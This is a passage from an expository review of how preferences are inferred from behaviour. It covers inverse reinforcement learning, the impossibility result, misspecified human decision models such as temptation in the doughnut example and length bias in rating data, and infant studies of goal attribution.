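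This is the weakest part of the argument. If people really do act by planning for things they value, the intended planner and reward function could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce their behavior. The indifferent planner would have to contain the same calculation and then discard the rewards, which would make it slightly longer. For the figure in the film, three numbers and the instruction to seek the highest total are enough to work out what it does at any wall, and a list of its movements would be much longer. But the shortest description of a human brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function.

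The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. "Ball −10, step +1, leap +3, seek the lowest total" is exactly as long as "ball +10, step −1, leap −3, seek the highest total." Any pair, however complex, can be reversed this way, because two changes of sign take hardly any code.

A small difference in length wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the reversed pair takes four more binary digits to describe, and the observer halves the probability of an explanation for each extra digit. The odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the intended pair, and they stay the same after a million films because both pairs predict every film equally well.

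Designers could also choose a programming language in which the intended pair is very short, but to build that language they would already have to know which pair was right. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist and limit their result to "reasonable" ones.

When two theories always make the same predictions, physicists can use either one to make them, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. A machine that only predicts people could likewise use either the original pair or the reversed one. But the choice matters for a machine meant to give people what they want, because one pair would lead it to bring the ball and the other to take it away.

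### Adding assumptions by hand

Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer needs what they call *normative assumptions* to infer preferences. These are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but with a few of them the observer might learn the rest from data. They compare this limit to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

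In the social security example, such an assumption separates preferences from mistakes. People offer more for chocolate when it tastes better, and they also offer more after thinking of a high number. Nearly everyone would call taste part of the preference and the number's effect a mistake, but a record of offers and circumstances doesn't contain that distinction, so whoever interprets the record has to add it.

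Restricting the planner is the most common way to do this. For example, requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the figure that seeks the lowest total. Evans and colleagues also allow for particular mistakes, such as impatience or false beliefs. Once the list of planners is short enough, only the milder ambiguity about rewards remains, but the true planner may not be on the list.

A more ambitious approach explains biases as good uses of limited thinking time, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. The observer could then work out which planner people have instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult, and that it treats what evolution selected for as what people want. The two differ when someone uses contraception, for example.

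Choices alone can leave open whether a particular choice was a mistake. Suppose someone orders tea nine times out of ten and coffee the tenth time. Economists usually explain the coffee by a passing, unobserved taste, while many computer scientists assume that people choose partly at random. Kang proved that the standard versions of these accounts are equivalent, so no record of choices can tell them apart. Yet the first implies that coffee was the better drink for that person that day, while the second implies that tea would still have been better.

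### What the person believes

Beliefs are also unknown. A figure that leaps over empty floor on its way to a ball may enjoy leaping, or it may think a wall that used to be there still is. An observer who is free to attribute any rewards and beliefs to the figure can explain almost anything it does.

In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust write that economists usually deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. Researchers can then measure those probabilities and solve for the rewards. Some newer methods work directly from records of what happened next, without estimating beliefs, but Rawat and Rust point out that these rely on the same assumption.

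Few human decisions have a clear goal, but when one does, researchers can sometimes treat the goal as known and infer the person's beliefs rather than their preferences. Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players deciding where to serve. They could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they estimated what the players believed about their chances. They attribute the players' less than optimal serving to distorted beliefs.

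Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much predictions of an agent's behaviour depend on its beliefs, even when the observer can see the rewards and knows that the agent always picks what it thinks is best. They write about AI systems, but the argument would apply to any such agent. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by the patient's blood pressure. The AI has correctly learned that, for ordinary patients, treatment A works 40% of the time and treatment B works 60% of the time.

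The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs about how the body works, both of which fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, treatment B works for 80% of the new patients and treatment A for 20%. Under the other, treatment A works for 80% and treatment B for 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past decisions which treatment it will choose.

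Seeing the AI's past behavior narrows the possible range of its estimate of B's advantage over A from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in more environments tightens such limits, sometimes enough to rule out a decision. But the observer can't rule out anything if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, or if the AI's real objective might be unrelated to the one the observer measures.

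### Intervening and asking

If watching a person isn't enough, an observer can change what happens to them and see how they react. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when this helps. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from experience how often each one gives a reward, while the observer sees only the choices.

Suppose a café serves a good meal on 40% of visits, and a customer mistakes half of the bad meals for good ones. The meal then seems good to the customer on 70% of visits (40% + 30%). A customer with accurate judgment, at a café where 70% of meals are good, would have the same experiences and so make the same choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on choices can distinguish these two customers better than guessing. In their simulations, three ways of classifying users were right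 half the time. An observer who also knew how good the meals were could gradually tell the two apart.

Confirmation bias leads users to overlook bad results from an option they already think well of. Making a user's favorite option fail several times in a row tests for this bias. An unbiased user soon abandons the option, while a biased one hardly notices the failures. In simulations, 16 failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. When users were free to switch, the test took 27 rounds and an unbiased user saw about 10 failures on average.

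The two results concern different biases, so they don't quite show that intervention succeeds where observation fails. Biechy and colleagues don't know whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. Their test can't detect the simpler bias in a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because a forced failure feels the same to that user as to anyone else. They also tested no human users. They note that 16 consecutive failures would drive most people away, and they think real systems should never fake results.

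The test works because the observer only has to distinguish two kinds of user. If there were more kinds, a customer who kept returning to a terrible café might be one who likes it. Interventions therefore don't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which the observer already knows how the person would react to every possible event.

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem by itself, because answering a question is also behavior. An agent that always seeks the lowest total could say "I want the ball" for the same reason that it jumps the wall. The answer becomes useful if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. Repacholi and Gopnik's 18-month-olds needed a similar assumption to conclude that a delighted face meant the experimenter liked broccoli. This assumption is usually good, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order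 of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

### Whether shared assumptions are true

The argument applies to human observers too, yet people constantly attribute preferences to one another and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

The infant studies suggest what some of these assumptions might be. The efficiency assumption restricts the planner by ruling out one that is trying to fail. Expecting people to reach for objects rather than places restricts the rewards. An infant who assumed both could watch someone reach over a wall and settle on one explanation, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would have endlessly many.

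Researchers face the same ambiguity when they interpret infants' looking times. An infant who thought the figure was trying to avoid the ball, but was hopelessly bad at it, would expect it to walk once the wall was gone. So would an infant who thought it wanted the ball, and both would look longer at the unnecessary jump. Looking times can therefore show what infants predict, but not which explanation they hold. Helping is better evidence. When a woman tugged at the wrong box, toddlers opened the one with the toy inside, as if she wanted the toy, though this interpretation assumes that they were trying to help.

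If people share these assumptions, that explains why they agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. Observers who all shared the reversed assumption would agree just as often, and would all conclude that the figure hates the ball. When a lamp on the floor makes everyone mistake hollows for bumps, they can discover the mistake by touching the surface, but they have no equivalent way to check a preference they have inferred.

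Evolution is only a partial check on the assumptions people use to infer preferences from behavior. It could certainly have removed assumptions that led to bad predictions, because people who misread others would have fared badly. It could also have favored people whose help others returned, which is a reason to trust ordinary attributions over reversed ones. But people sometimes reward others for things that are bad for them, as when a smoker who is trying to quit pays a shopkeeper for cigarettes.

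Another response, on a view like Dennett's, is that wanting the ball just is behaving in ways that an observer can best predict by assuming a desire for it. The figure that "hates" the ball but reliably pursues it would then be a figure that wants the ball, described in a confusing way. This seems plausible for the figure, which never shows any sign of conflict. It helps much less with a smoker who buys a pack every morning and throws half of it away every night. One observer could treat the purchase as the preference and the throwing away as a passing mood, while another could treat the purchase as the mistake. They could disagree about whether to hide the cigarettes even if they shared every assumption that infants make about walls, balls and reaching hands.

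## Errors that follow from a wrong model of human decision-making

An observer who infers preferences from behavior has to assume something about how people decide, and people rarely decide exactly as assumed. Researchers call this mismatch *misspecification*. Some mismatches hardly matter, but others lead the observer to misrank a person's preferences, no matter how much behavior they see.

### A doughnut on the way to lunch

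*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who goes out for lunch and takes the shortest path toward a vegetarian café. The path leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes in when she reaches it. Another branch of the same shop was slightly closer to where she started.

An observer who assumes that people always choose optimally can't explain why Alice stopped at the farther doughnut branch on her way to the café. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

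An observer who allows for random mistakes can explain why Alice ate a doughnut at the farther branch, but will tend to favor the explanation that needs the smallest mistake. If Alice loves doughnuts, she only walked a few extra steps, whereas if she much prefers the café, she gave up the lunch she wanted. The observer will probably conclude that Alice likes doughnuts, or that she chooses almost at random.

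Most people would suggest that Alice gave in to temptation. To include temptation in a model, Evans and colleagues used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $R$ that is $d$ steps away has a present value of

$$\frac{R}{1 + kd},$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the person discounts the future. If $k$ is 1 and each step is a day, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind. This can't happen with the constant discount factor $\gamma$, because each extra day then reduces a reward by the same proportion.

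Suppose a doughnut is worth 3 to Alice and lunch at the café is worth 7. The nearer branch of the doughnut shop is 5 steps away. In the opposite direction, the farther branch is 6 steps away and the café is 9.

| | Value when Alice sets out | Value one step from the farther branch |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at the nearer branch | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| Doughnut at the farther branch | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/2 = 1.50 |
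| Lunch at the café | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/5 = 1.40 |

Alice sets off for the café but changes her mind at the door of the doughnut shop. An observer who knows that $k$ is 1 can infer that she values the café between 1.67 and 2.5 times as much as a doughnut. If she valued the café less, she would have gone to the nearer branch of the doughnut shop, and if she valued it more, she would have walked past the farther one. Her walk seemed to show that she preferred doughnuts, but it is evidence that she prefers the café.

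Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Her friend Beth has the same tastes but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route is 11 steps, the café is worth 7/12 = 0.58 to her when she sets out, which is still better than a doughnut from either branch. An observer who allows only for random mistakes would interpret Beth's detour as one.

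### What people made of the same walks

In the first of three experiments, 120 people learned that the walker knew the neighborhood and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated highest the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the farther one better, and that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk were the same for the model and the participants.

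In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. 54% of them thought the person preferred the café, and the model that accounts for temptation gave this a probability of 0.59. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a mistake. With only 50 people, 54% isn't reliably different from an even split, so the close match may be due to chance. But if people had only counted visits, a clear majority should have said the person preferred doughnuts.

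### Wrong ideas about how things work

Alice knew where everything was and how walking works, but players of the computer game Lunar Lander often don't understand how their spacecraft moves. They have to land it between two flags, but they crash frequently and play as if gravity were weaker than it is. An observer who assumes they understand the physics might conclude they meant to come down where they did.

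*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that players choose well according to their own understanding of the physics. It keeps the Boltzmann formula but calculates the value of each action from the consequences the player expects rather than the real ones. The observer then has to find out what the player expects, since a player who steers into a cliff may think it is a landing pad.

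Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by first watching people do tasks whose goals the observer already knew. A single task isn't enough, because the observer could always suppose that the player thinks every button leads straight to the target. In Lunar Lander, one set of beliefs had to explain flights to nine different landing sites.

In a simulated grid world, this method accurately inferred the rewards of agents with false beliefs, while the standard method, which assumes that the agent's beliefs are true, did not. Estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is the extreme case of the same difficulty.

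Twelve people then played the game. Their actions best fit a version of the game that ran slower than the real one. A program used this slower version to infer where each player was trying to go and steered the spacecraft there. Players landed more often and crashed less, and their average agreement that the spacecraft had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

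This is good evidence that the learned physics was useful, but weaker evidence that it matched what the players believed. The program also made the spacecraft fly about 30% slower, which would help someone who understood gravity perfectly but reacted slowly. The experiment with people tested only whether the program could tell where a player wanted to go next. Reddy and colleagues tested inferring full reward functions only in simulation.

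### When a bias helps the observer

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that perfectly rational people are often not the easiest to understand. A rational person who prefers tea to coffee always orders tea, whether the preference is slight or strong. If people instead choose according to the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, someone who values tea 1 unit more orders it 73% of the time, and someone who values it 3 units more orders it 95% of the time, so how often they mistakenly order coffee shows how strong the preference is.

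Systematic biases can reveal preferences too. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The observer gave the three-step drivers' true preferences a geometric mean probability of 50%, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

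Chan and colleagues also simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including optimism, impatience and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random worlds. For every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses, some strength of the bias made preferences easier to infer than from perfectly rational behavior.

These advantages depend on the observer knowing the bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$, the inferred preferences could be worse than no inference at all. Suppose an agent walks to a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. An observer who assumes the agent considered both will conclude the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The high $\beta$ probably made these errors worse, since an observer who expects few mistakes becomes confident quickly.

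In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still inferred preferences better than one that assumed random mistakes. Even assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness was better than assuming none. These results all come from simulated agents, because there is no independent record of real people's true preferences to check the inferences against.

Uncertainty, like bias, can be informative about preferences. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved that when people choose between two options without knowing all the facts, less certain decisions make their preferences easier to identify. For example, when a diagnosis is obvious, every doctor does the same thing, so the choice reveals little about a doctor's preferences. But a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%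 must think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

### Preferences still being discovered

Unlike Alice, Beth and the Lunar Lander players, someone who has just subscribed to a film service may not yet know what they like. They may watch comedies, horror films and documentaries before deciding that they prefer thrillers. An observer who assumes that their taste was settled from the start will give too much weight to the early choices.

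Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from someone like this. They measure how well the person is learning by *regret*, which is the difference between what the person would have gained by making the best choice every time and what they gained in fact:

$$\text{regret}(T) = T\,R_{\text{best}} - \big(R(a_1) + R(a_2) + \dots + R(a_T)\big),$$

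where $T$ is the number of choices, $R_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best option and $a_t$ is the choice at time $t$. They call a person a *no-regret learner* if average regret per choice shrinks toward zero. For example, if total regret after $T$ evenings is $\sqrt{T}$, the average is 0.1 after 100 evenings and 0.01 after 10,000.

An observer can find the best option for this kind of learner by assuming it is whatever the learner chose last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, a service that always recommends the previous evening's genre has a total regret at most 1 higher than the viewer's. Its average regret therefore approaches zero as the viewer's does.

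But the observer can't recover the full reward function. A viewer who chooses thrillers every evening has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, or every genre is worth the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably tell such cases apart. So when the service runs out of thrillers, the viewer's past choices give it no basis for suggesting a comedy over a horror film.

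The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Suppose the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of each genre's value that become more accurate over time. Early errors then matter less as the viewer keeps choosing, and the observer can infer differences in value from how often the viewer picks each genre. If $\beta$ is 1 and the viewer settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%, comedies are worth ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more than horror films. Values are harder to infer for genres the viewer rarely chooses, which weakens the guarantee that the observer can recover these differences.

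Both models of the learner assume that people eventually find out what they like. The economic theory in *Preference Discovery* gives reasons to doubt this. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people may never learn whether they like things that are rare or expensive, or that make a bad first impression. Their choices do stabilize, but not necessarily on what they would like best. If someone watched one bad thriller at 15 and never tried another, the rule of recommending their last choice will repeat their mistake indefinitely.

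### Which errors do harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Their stricter test is whether the inferred reward function ranks every policy, or way of behaving, in the same order as the true one. Their more lenient test is whether the two functions have the same best policies.

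| What the observer assumes | How people in fact behave | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality with a particular $\beta$ | Boltzmann rationality with a different $\beta$ | The order of all policies |
| Boltzmann rationality | The best action is always the most frequent, but mistakes follow some other pattern | Which policies are best |
| Boltzmann rationality | In some situations, a worse action is the most frequent | Nothing |
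| Optimal choice | In any other way | Nothing |
| A particular discount factor and particular consequences of actions | They discount differently or expect different consequences | Nothing |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless here because it only scales all the rewards by the same factor, except that it can mislead an observer who has seen only a few actions, as in the corridor.

The doughnut shop is a problem for the reason given in the rows about Boltzmann rationality. An observer can safely model someone as noisy if they usually pick the better lunch but sometimes slip, even if the slips don't follow the Boltzmann formula. But whenever Alice stands at the door of the shop, going in is her most likely action, so watching her a thousand times would only make the observer more certain that she likes doughnuts best.

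A wrong discount factor can cause a similar mistake. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 can have a prize worth 8 now or one worth 9 in two steps. They take the first, because the later prize is worth 9 × 0.81 = 7.3 to them now. An observer who thinks that people don't mind waiting will conclude that the first prize is more valuable, and will give the person the wrong prize when both are available immediately. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

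These results require an exact match between the inferred and true rankings. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct answers, but left the question for later work. When they measured the size of the errors directly in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

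Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the observer's model and still lead the observer to infer a very wrong reward function. But their example has the person deviate from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice.

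They then prove that this can't happen, on average, under a further condition. Roughly, making something more rewarding must never make a person less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true rewards and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. $D$ is the average difference between the person's action probabilities and the model's, measured by a standard quantity (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant $c$ is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the rewards. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards.

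For people who are more shortsighted than the observer assumes, Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on $D$. It is proportional to

$$\frac{|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)},$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the assumed discount factor and $\gamma^*$ is the person's own. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the fraction is 5. If they are 0.99 and 0.98, it is 50, although the two factors are closer together. The actual error may be far below either limit, but the formula suggests that small mistakes about patience matter more when people plan far ahead.

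Hong and colleagues also tested this on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander. They trained a program to imitate the players and gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to exact imitation. The inferred rewards became more accurate as the model became more like the human players.

The two research groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues assume that behavior would determine the rewards if the decision model were right, and in their Lunar Lander experiment the only unknown was one number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, so an error in the decision model can lead to errors about rewards in many more ways. They note that a wrong discount factor does no harm if the observer already knows that the person cares about a single event. Human preferences are much more complicated than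 the position of a landing pad, so Skalse and Abate's pessimistic results seem closer to the real problem.

The observer can't rely on a poor fit to reveal a wrong model of human decision-making. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard noise model can explain any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring. The model can therefore fit well even if people decide in some other way and have different rewards from the ones inferred. With more data or a more capable learning system, the observer would fit the same wrong model more precisely.

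### Learning the biases from data

If assuming people's biases is risky, a machine could try to learn them instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that learned how a person plans without being told which biases to look for.

They still had to assume that a person has the same biases across similar tasks. If someone planned differently every time, the observer could never separate the person's way of planning from their rewards, because each task would present a new combination of the two. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the results, the biases were difficult to learn even with this assumption, unless the observer had some prior knowledge about them.

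The learned planner also had only a very limited advantage over assuming Boltzmann rationality, according to Chan and colleagues. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network, which was less dependable than an exact planning algorithm. That explanation may no longer apply, because neural networks have improved greatly since 2019. But better networks would not remove the need for prior knowledge, which comes from the ambiguity of behavior.

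Reddy and colleagues got that knowledge from tasks whose goals the observer already knows. This works well for a game with marked landing sites, but equivalent tasks are harder to find for preferences about careers or friendships.

### When people compare two answers

Developers often train language models on human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developers use many such choices to estimate how good each answer is. The usual formula, known as the *Bradley-Terry model*, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

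$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the rewards. It treats a rater who picks the worse answer as having made a random error, which is more likely when the answers are close in quality.

Random errors do little harm. Suppose careful raters would choose answer A 90% of the time, but one rater in five picks at random without reading. Raters then choose A 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. The estimated difference in reward falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still has the higher estimated reward.

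Now suppose that raters are biased toward long answers. When two answers are equally good, raters pick the longer one 65% of the time, which the model fits as a reward of 0.62 for length. A short answer whose quality is worth 0.41 more would win 60% of comparisons with a worse answer of the same length. Against a longer one it wins only 45%, so the model gives the worse answer the higher reward.

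As with Alice's doughnut, the worse option is now chosen more often. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to write longer answers even where shorter ones are better. Developers could add length to the formula as a separate influence and remove its effect afterward, but only if they suspect that length is the problem and have decided that raters don't value it for its own sake.

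### Limits on how badly people do

Some recent work avoids describing people's mistakes at all. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask only for a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. For person $k$ with policy $\pi_k$, the true reward function $r$ has to satisfy

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k,$$

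where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns and $\epsilon_k$ is the limit. Each person rules out the reward functions under which they would have done worse than their limit allows. The observer keeps the ones that nobody has ruled out, so additional people can only narrow the choice.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. Each simulated person knew about one portal and walked past the others. A method based on Boltzmann rationality inferred high rewards for whatever people did most often, which was mostly walking past portals. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, its error barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. The new method's error fell from 0.39 to 0.04, although no one in the group was close to optimal.

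Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five different tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. After learning from all five, the model preferred perfect solutions to near-perfect ones 75% of the time. The Boltzmann-style method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They also prove that methods based on Bradley-Terry comparisons between demonstrators can keep a fixed error, even with data good enough for the new method to get as close to the truth as desired.

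Someone still has to supply the limits. Limits that are too strict rule out the true rewards, while limits that are too loose rule out hardly anything. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. Checking is easier for arithmetic, which has known right answers, than for what a person wants for lunch.

The method also works best when different people make different mistakes. If everyone in town stops at the doughnut shop by mistake on the way to the café, the limits have to be loose enough to allow for that, and they then also allow for a town that likes doughnuts. To choose among the remaining reward functions, Kim and colleagues pick the one that most favors the demonstrators over a much worse baseline, such as someone who acts at random. The townspeople eat far more doughnuts than such a person would, so this rule would lead to the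 conclusion that they like doughnuts best.

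## Whether the assumptions must be built in or can be learned

Designers build assumptions about how people decide into a preference-learning system. Infants are either born with assumptions about other people's actions or learn them very early. If infants learn them, a machine might be able to learn similar assumptions from data.

The first experiment with Velcro mittens suggested that infants learn about other people's actions from their own. A baby who reaches for a rattle finds out that going around an obstacle takes effort, so she might also learn from her own actions to expect other people to act efficiently. Researchers have since tested this, again with three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up.

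### Before infants can reach

In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) gave 20 three-month-olds Velcro mittens and three minutes with a ball and a bear that stuck to the mittens. Another 20 infants had the same toys but mittens without Velcro, and 20 more had no training. All 60 infants then watched a person reach over a barrier to get the ball. For the test, the researchers removed the barrier, and the person reached either in the same arc as before or straight across the table.

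Only the infants who had worn Velcro mittens looked reliably longer at the unnecessary arc (p = 0.015). The other two groups tended to look longer at the straight reach, which was new to them. In another experiment, all 52 infants wore Velcro mittens, but for half of them the barrier stood beyond the ball and blocked nothing. That half showed no preference at test, while the other half again looked longer at the arc.

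This seems to support the idea that infants learn from acting, though the training could hardly have taught them that people go around things only when they have to, because there was no barrier on the table where they played. Skerry and colleagues suggest that it taught them what the person was trying to get. An infant who has never moved anything by touching it may not realize that a person closing a hand on a ball is trying to get the ball, and an observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell whether a path is efficient.

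If that explanation is right, infants shouldn't need mittens when they can see clearly what a hand does. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) tested this with 152 three-month-olds who had no training. In some films the person picked up the ball, and in others the ball lit up and made a sound. In every row of the table except the fourth, infants had first seen a barrier in the person's way.

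| What the hand did | Infants | Unnecessary arc | Straight reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the ball, wearing a glove | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Picked up the ball, bare | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Touched the ball, which lit up | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| The same, but the barrier had never been in the way | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Stopped 2 cm short of the ball, which lit up half a second later | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
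| Repeat: touched the ball, which lit up | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
| Repeat: stopped short of the ball | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

When a touch lit up the ball, infants looked longer at the unnecessary arc, and a repeat of the experiment found the same result. The effect disappeared when there was a small gap between the hand and the ball. The results for picking up the ball were weaker (p = 0.06 for the two versions combined). Liu and colleagues point out that lifting depends on grip and weight, which infants can't see, while the effect of a touch on the light is visible.

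These infants may still understand less than six-month-olds, who can compare two curved jumps. The three-month-olds only had to tell an arc from a straight line, and they may have looked longer at the arc because something had disappeared from a familiar path.

*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reanalyzed the original data from 650 infants in eight papers to find out what matters most. After allowing for age, Liu and Almeida found the strongest effects for two features of the films, whether the action had a visible effect on contact and whether the goal was clear.

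The results in Liu and Almeida's *Supplemental Materials for the manuscript Knowing before doing* favor mittens training more than that summary suggests. In films that tested efficiency, a visible effect on contact added about 2.2 seconds to infants' preference for the unexpected event, and mittens training added about 1.8. In films that tested which object a person wanted, clear evidence of the goal added 3.4 seconds, while training added only 1.0, which was not reliably more than zero. A stricter analysis, which allowed for experiments in the same paper sharing their methods, left all of these estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the simpler analysis fit the data better. The efficiency data came from only two papers, Skerry's and Liu's.

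Training therefore seems to help infants attribute goals, but they can do so without it. What they learn from it may also be quite narrow. According to Liu and colleagues, infants who have worn the mittens attribute goals to another person only if that person wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. *Exploring infant action processing* (2026) raises the possibility that the benefit comes from what infants find out about objects while acting, rather than from the movements themselves.

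Practice may matter more for complicated actions. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) trained nine-month-olds to use a tool and found that they then understood other people's actions better (*Infant action understanding*). The benefit was greatest for infants who had been less skilled at using one object to get another. But much of the wider evidence linking infants' own skills to their understanding of others is correlational, as *The sticky mittens paradigm* points out, and a baby who develops quickly may be ahead in both.

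Woo and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the idea that infants learn about goals by acting. They argue that it is unclear how a baby who starts with only sensations would discover that her own movements have goals.

The assumptions may have different origins. Infants may well learn to expect that reaches are for objects, since three-month-olds don't seem to have this expectation. The efficiency assumption appears earlier, but it could also be learned, because by three months infants have had time to watch people pick things up many times. Newborns look longer at films in which one object seems to cause another to move, but nobody has shown that they see people as causes.

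### The same films for infants and machines

Researchers can control what a machine has seen, which they can't fully do with an infant. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned several classic infant experiments into animations that both infants and machines can watch. Each problem begins with eight films of a simple shape moving around a grid, seen from above. Two possible endings follow, and a machine passes if its predictions are further off for the ending the designers consider unexpected.

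Before the test, machines can train on thousands of other films, all with expected endings. These films contain parts of the test problems but never a whole one. In some, the agent crosses the grid to the only object there. In others, it chooses between two objects right beside it. To predict that an agent will cross the grid to the object it prefers, a machine has to combine what it learns from both kinds of film.

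In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues showed the benchmark's six tasks to 11-month-olds over video calls. They collected 288 sessions from 58 infants, 32 of whom completed every task.

| Task | Ending the benchmark treats as unexpected | What infants did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The objects trade places, and the agent goes to the one it used to ignore | Looked longer at it (p = 0.049) |
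| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, not a new one, goes to the object it used to ignore | Tended to look longer at the new agent (p = 0.071) |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to the object it used to ignore, though its usual one is within reach | No difference (p = 0.89) |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes an unnecessary detour | Looked longer at it (p = 0.008) |
| Inefficient agent | Neither, because the agent has always taken unnecessary detours | No reliable difference (p = 0.12) |
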